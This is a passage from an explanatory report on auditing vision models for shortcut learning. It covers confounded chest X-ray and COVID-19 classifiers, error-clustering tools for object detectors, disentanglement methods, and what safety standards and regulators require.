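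Whether a correction appears to have worked also depends on the measure used. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision of any class, where precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct. Suppose a test set has 100 images of a rare class and 10,000 others. A correction raises accuracy on the rare class from 60% to 90%, but false alarms on the other images rise from 1% to 5%. Precision for the rare class then falls from 60 in 160 (38%) to 90 in 590 (15%). Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

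### A procedure for checking a repair

1. **Hold out counterexamples before correcting anything.** Set aside about 100 images per group for the final test, and use a separate set to choose settings. If there aren't enough, collect more before trying more methods. Some of the test images should come from a different source than the retraining images, in case the new images share a spurious feature of their own.
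2. **Report every group before and after the repair.** Give the number of images and a confidence interval for each. With two known spurious features, there are four groups per label, including those where only one feature misleads. Compare the two models on the same images. If the repair fixes 18 waterbirds on land and breaks 6, the difference is $(18-6)/\sqrt{18+6}\approx 2.4$ standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement.
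3. **Repeat the error analysis.** Run the repaired model on fresh labelled images and correlate its errors with the full list of features, not just the repaired one. Use the same shuffling test as in the first audit. If the old feature still goes with errors, change it in the image to find out whether the model still depends on it.
4. **Look for new error correlations.** Mark each image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and search for features that are common among the marked images. If most of them contain a watermark, for example, confirm the pattern on other images, then add or remove the watermark to see whether predictions change. Run the same edits on the old model, since it may have depended on the watermark just as much while another cue hid the problem.

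## Applying the audit to medical images and driving

A chest X-ray contains traces of where and how it was taken. If one hospital has far more pneumonia patients than another, a classifier can improve its score by recognising the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

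Their measure was the AUC, here the chance that a random pneumonia image gets a higher score than a random image without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The counts explain why. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of the others come from NIH. When there are only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of these shares:

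$$\frac{0.915+0.799}{2}\approx 0.857,$$

which is close to the value on the test images. A network trained on both hospitals had these results:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC at either hospital. In about 73% of the pooled comparisons, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the image without it is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. The network did no worse in Indiana than within the hospitals it was trained on, which suggests that the pooled figure was inflated. Anyone with images from several hospitals can check for this inflation by computing the AUC within each one.

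A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether pneumonia predictions depended on the hospital, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate, the pneumonia network did about equally well on pooled test images and on images from Indiana. When the rates differed about tenfold, it did better on the pooled images but not on the Indiana images.

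Heatmaps showed that the markers for the left or right side of the body helped identify NIH images, but so did many other regions. Cropping out the markers therefore probably wouldn't remove the cue.

### COVID-19, ink marks and chest drains

Early COVID-19 datasets had an even stronger correlation, because many took their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), whose researchers studied such models, calls this worst-case confounding. A model can then classify the training images perfectly by recognising which source each image came from. Group DRO and last-layer retraining can't fix this with the same data, because it contains no COVID-19 images from the other source.

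In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a model representative of dozens of published ones and varied it slightly. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, and accuracy dropped on new datasets.

DeGrave and colleagues point out that a model may do well at a new hospital by relying on shortcuts that also work there. For example, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model could use signs of a portable machine to predict disease at all of them. External test images should therefore include cases with the suspected cue but not the disease, and cases with the disease but not the cue.

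Skin images offer a more direct test, because a suspected cue is easy to add. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues compared pictures of the same skin lesions with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark them. The ink made a melanoma classifier wrongly label many more harmless moles as melanoma. Since the lesions were the same, differences between patients can't explain the effect.

A label can also cover several kinds of patients, some much easier to recognise than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification in 2020. In one of their examples, many of the patients labelled with pneumothorax (collapsed lung) already had a chest drain. The classifier did much worse on patients without a drain, the ones a screening tool most needs to find. The overall score didn't show this gap because the labels didn't record treatment.

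### Using reports and metadata to find faults

Radiologists often mention drains and other devices in their reports, so an auditor can search the text as well as the images. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino, the clustering method described earlier, to chest X-rays with reports and metadata such as the viewing angle. A medical image-text model turns the images, reports and metadata into embeddings, which the program joins before clustering.

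To describe a group of errors, the program compares its words with those in a reference group of correctly classified images from the same class. A word $t$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{DS}(t)=\mu_{\text{err}}(t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(t),$$

where $\mu$ is the word's average weight in each group. The weight is high when a word is frequent in one report but rare in others. Subtracting the reference group removes words that simply describe the disease.

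The researchers trained classifiers with three kinds of planted fault. In one, images without pneumothorax usually showed supporting devices, such as tubes. In another, only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart showed the chest from the side. In the third, 30% of the labels for frontal images with an abnormal finding were wrong. They repeated each experiment 100 times with 1,000 training and 300 test images. The table gives the average precision at 10 for finding the planted group:

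| Information used for clustering | Spurious correlation | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| No clustering (share of all errors) | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Adding more information did not reliably help. For the spurious correlation, using all three sources was no better than using images alone. Metadata worked best for the rare side view, but it includes the viewing angle, so the input already contained the answer.

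The words were more useful than you would expect from the precision figures. "Tube" and "line" pointed to the devices, and "lateral" to the side view. For the wrong labels, the program found "portable", because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays. Someone who didn't know that might have blamed the portable machines. The method depends on what is in the reports and metadata, so it could easily miss a faint scanner artefact that nobody writes down.

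### Separating the disease from the confounder

If the suspected attribute is known and labelled, an engineer can try to keep it out of the part of the network that recognises the disease. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to do this. Their main approach splits the network's internal representation into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the confounder, and trains the network to minimise

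$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2).$$

$D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $D$ can be distance correlation, which is high when pairs of images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$, or mutual information, which a second network estimates during training.

On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the confounder was the patient's sex. The researchers selected training images so that one sex went with effusion and the other with its absence in 95% of cases. They did the same with scans of the retina, where the task was to find deposits called drusen and the confounder was an artificial image filter. In the inverted test sets, the correlation ran the other way. Confounder leakage is how accurately a simple classifier could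 read the confounder from $z_1$, where 50% is ideal:

| Method | Chest X-rays, original test AUC | Chest X-rays, inverted test AUC | Chest X-rays, confounder leakage | Retinal scans, inverted test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79% | 46% | 85% | 74% |
| Balanced sampling | 88% | 84% | 67% | 90% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% | 88% |
| Balanced sampling and distance correlation | 88% | 85% | 54% | 98% |
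| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% | 97% |

With standard training, the network did slightly worse than chance on the inverted chest X-rays. Balanced sampling, which repeats images of the rare combinations, fixed most of this. Adding the distance-correlation penalty gained only one more point, far less than the variation between training runs. The penalty's benefit was clearer on the retinal scans, although the confounder there was artificial.

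Müller and Berens also value the lower leakage, but the chest X-ray results suggest that leakage is a poor measure of dependence, since the disease classifier can ignore information that is present in $z_1$. Balanced sampling left much more information about sex in $z_1$ than the combined method did, but the two had almost the same accuracy on the inverted test.

The experiment may exaggerate how strongly an ordinary classifier would rely on sex, because even the standard network was trained to predict sex along with the disease and had only four numbers to represent both. All the methods need labels for the confounder, so they can be used only after it has been identified. An engineer who has those labels should probably try balanced sampling first.

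### Why object detectors are harder to audit

A car's camera system has to find objects as well as name them. An object detector draws a box around each one, and its score depends on how well the box matches one that a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}.$$

A detection normally counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU), the area where the detected and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, is above 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the side, the overlap is 3,000 pixels and the union is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.60. At 15 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.45, and the result counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although the detector found the person.

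A single photograph can contain correct detections, misses and false alarms, so marking the whole image as right or wrong loses information. If a detector misses each pedestrian 5% of the time, independently, an image with ten pedestrians has a 40% chance of containing a miss. Crowded streets would then look like a cause of errors even if crowding did not make the detector more likely to miss any one pedestrian.

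Misses and false alarms also need separate analyses. If $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FN$ the number of misses and $FP$ the number of false alarms, the two error rates are

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{TP+FP}.$$

The first is a share of all labelled objects and the second is a share of all detections. They correspond to Barlow's groupings by true label and by prediction. Darkness might cause a detector to miss pedestrians, while posters or statues cause false alarms. A single list of errors would mix the two kinds.

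### Clustering objects with their surroundings

*VISLIX* adapts error clustering to object detectors. For every detection or missed object, it computes one embedding of the object and another of a region twice as large. The larger region can show, for example, that a supposed car is a motorcycle's sidecar. The program clusters the misses and false alarms, then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster to estimate error rates. Language models then generate questions about individual errors for an image-description model and summarise its answers.

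Six engineers who had worked on driver assistance or automated driving tried the tool on general photographs from PASCAL, not driving data. One engineer suspected that snow caused errors and searched for cars in snowy weather. The resulting group had five false alarms, eight misses and, judging by the published rates, three correct detections, which gives a miss rate of 73%, compared with 22% for all cars. But the tool searched for errors that matched the description and counted correct detections only if they were close to those errors, so the true miss rate in snow could be much lower.

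The tool's explanations were sometimes wrong. One explanation was that a dog detector confused towels and pillows with dogs, when more likely the detector had found only part of a dog or the dog was partly hidden. The language model also often failed to account for how small an object was, even when the prompt gave its relative size.

The clusters were still useful for retraining. The researchers took eight groups of errors from a person detector, including people with horses and people inside vehicles, and retrieved similar training images. One more round of training on these images raised mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 75.4% to between 78.5% and 78.8%, while another round on the original images lowered it to 72.7%. This is encouraging, but the improvement was measured on the same validation set used to find the errors.

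### Testing descriptions of missed objects

GH-ESD, the method by Zhang and colleagues that tests whether errors increase with a proposed condition, starts with descriptions instead of clusters. Besides the conditions that a language model proposes from general knowledge, it uses descriptions formed from captions of objects in the dataset. The score for how well an object fits a description is the vision-language model's preference for "yes" over "no":

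$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. The program sorts the objects with scores above 0.5 and fits a line relating error to score within a sliding window. It keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 20% to 50% as the score goes from 0.6 to 0.9, the slope is 1.

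Picking the steepest of many windows favours chance patterns, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. A version that used rank correlation did about as well and remained stable after correction for the number of tests, so it seems safer.

The researchers built a benchmark from the errors that four detectors and a segmentation model made on about 12,000 images, nearly a third of them driving scenes. Experts defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. For the detectors, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of attributes. GH-ESD did better on misses (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64).

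Descriptions can also express relations that separate attributes can't. For example, "bicycle partially occluded by a person" indicates what is hiding the bicycle, which "bicycle" and "occluded" don't. An automatic judge considered 74% of the 102 groups reported by GH-ESD relevant to a known failure, compared with 36% of the 3,666 reported by HiBug2.

To repair a bicycle detector, the researchers used an adapted version of Group DRO to give more weight to training images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on all bicycle images reached 28.6%. The researchers did not test Group DRO on randomly chosen images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from finding the right group.

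### Missed pedestrians in the dark

Lighting, clothing and occlusion often occur together, so an auditor has to separate their effects before attributing errors to one of them. The same difficulty applies to earlier findings that *VISLIX* cites, which indicate that bad weather can hinder car detection and that skin tone may affect pedestrian detection.

Suppose that a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 25% at night, whatever they wear. If 60% of the people in dark clothes appear at night but only 20% of those in light clothes do, the miss rates (with invented numbers) are:

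| Clothing | By day | At night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Dark | 5% | 25% | 17% |

Overall, the detector misses people in dark clothes almost twice as often as other people, but clothing has no effect when error rates are compared within each lighting condition. Adding daytime photographs of people in dark clothes would therefore do little to help. The comparison should also account for the pedestrian's size in the image and how much of the body is visible.

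### Workers and excavators

A machine that recognises every object can still misjudge a scene. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two small multimodal language models whether a construction worker was close enough to an excavator to be hit. Zhou used 355 scenes and made three versions of each: one without a worker, one with a worker far from the machine, and one with the same worker near it. The score below is the model's preference for "hazard" over "safe", where a positive number favours "hazard":

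| Version of the scene | Qwen2.5-VL score | Qwen2.5-VL answers "hazard" | InternVL3.5 score | InternVL3.5 answers "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11.0% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 76.1% | 8.03 | 100% |
| Worker nearby | 1.31 | 84.8% | 9.06 | 100% |

For Qwen, adding a distant worker raised the score by 1.48, which is 2.4 times the further 0.62 from moving the worker close. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2, but a picture of an excavator alone was enough for a "hazard" answer. Greater distance hardly reduced false alarms. Qwen still raised one in 66% of the quarter of scenes where the worker was farthest from the machine.

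This hazard can't occur without a worker, so Qwen's error looks more like overemphasis on a relevant feature than reliance on a spurious one. Ignoring workers would not fix the error, because the model needs to give more weight to where they are.

The result also holds for unedited photographs. In 140 that all contained a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes but also 62 of the 70 safe ones. Qwen would have looked much more capable on a test set in which many safe scenes had no worker.

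Zhou argues that the models represent the distance but don't use it enough. A linear classifier trained on their internal activations distinguished near from far workers with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own answers. But on the unedited photographs, the classifier for Qwen scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. The argument is convincing for the edited scenes, but poor spatial recognition may still be part of the problem in real ones.

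Switching off individual units, or groups of the attention heads that pass information between parts of the input, did not solve the problem. Zhou then adjusted Qwen's activations only when the linear classifier classified the worker as far away. This raised the share of distant workers correctly judged safe to 58%. Changing the decision threshold instead gave 36% at the same detection rate for nearby workers. The adjustment did not change InternVL's answers, and it depends on the classifier that failed on real photographs.

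### What safety standards and regulators ask for

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when no component is broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, which are features of a driving scene that can lead a system to behave dangerously, and then assess and reduce the resulting risk. ISO/PAS 8800 specifically covers AI in road vehicles, including the data developers use and the evidence that a system is safe enough.

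Correlating errors with features can suggest triggering conditions, such as a partly hidden pedestrian at night. Changing the condition in the images can then test whether it affects the detector. A safety assessment must also establish how often the condition occurs on the road and whether the vehicle still avoids a collision, perhaps because it detects the pedestrian in a later frame or with another sensor. Error rates on still images aren't enough to determine either.

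An audit also doesn't show that the list of conditions is complete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistics may miss failures that are rare in the dataset, and that automatically generated descriptions may leave some out. Even for a known condition, finding no errors is weak evidence that the detector is reliable unless there are many images. If a detector makes no errors on $n$ independent examples, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate is about $3/n$. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, the detector would therefore have to be tested on about 3,000 pedestrians in that condition and detect them all.

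The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers of AI-enabled medical devices analyse performance in subgroups of patients. An error audit can add subgroups that nobody thought to list, such as pneumothorax patients without a chest drain, but it can't make up for a lack of patients. The Indiana collection, for example, had only 39 X-rays labelled as pneumonia. If a model found 31 of them, its sensitivity would be 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 91%.

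Evidence from systems in use is scarce. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reported that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, one of the faulty COVID-19 models, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The successful repairs with VISLIX and GH-ESD were on research detectors. None of the studies described here audited the errors of a deployed medical or driving system, corrected the system, and then ran a fresh test in use.
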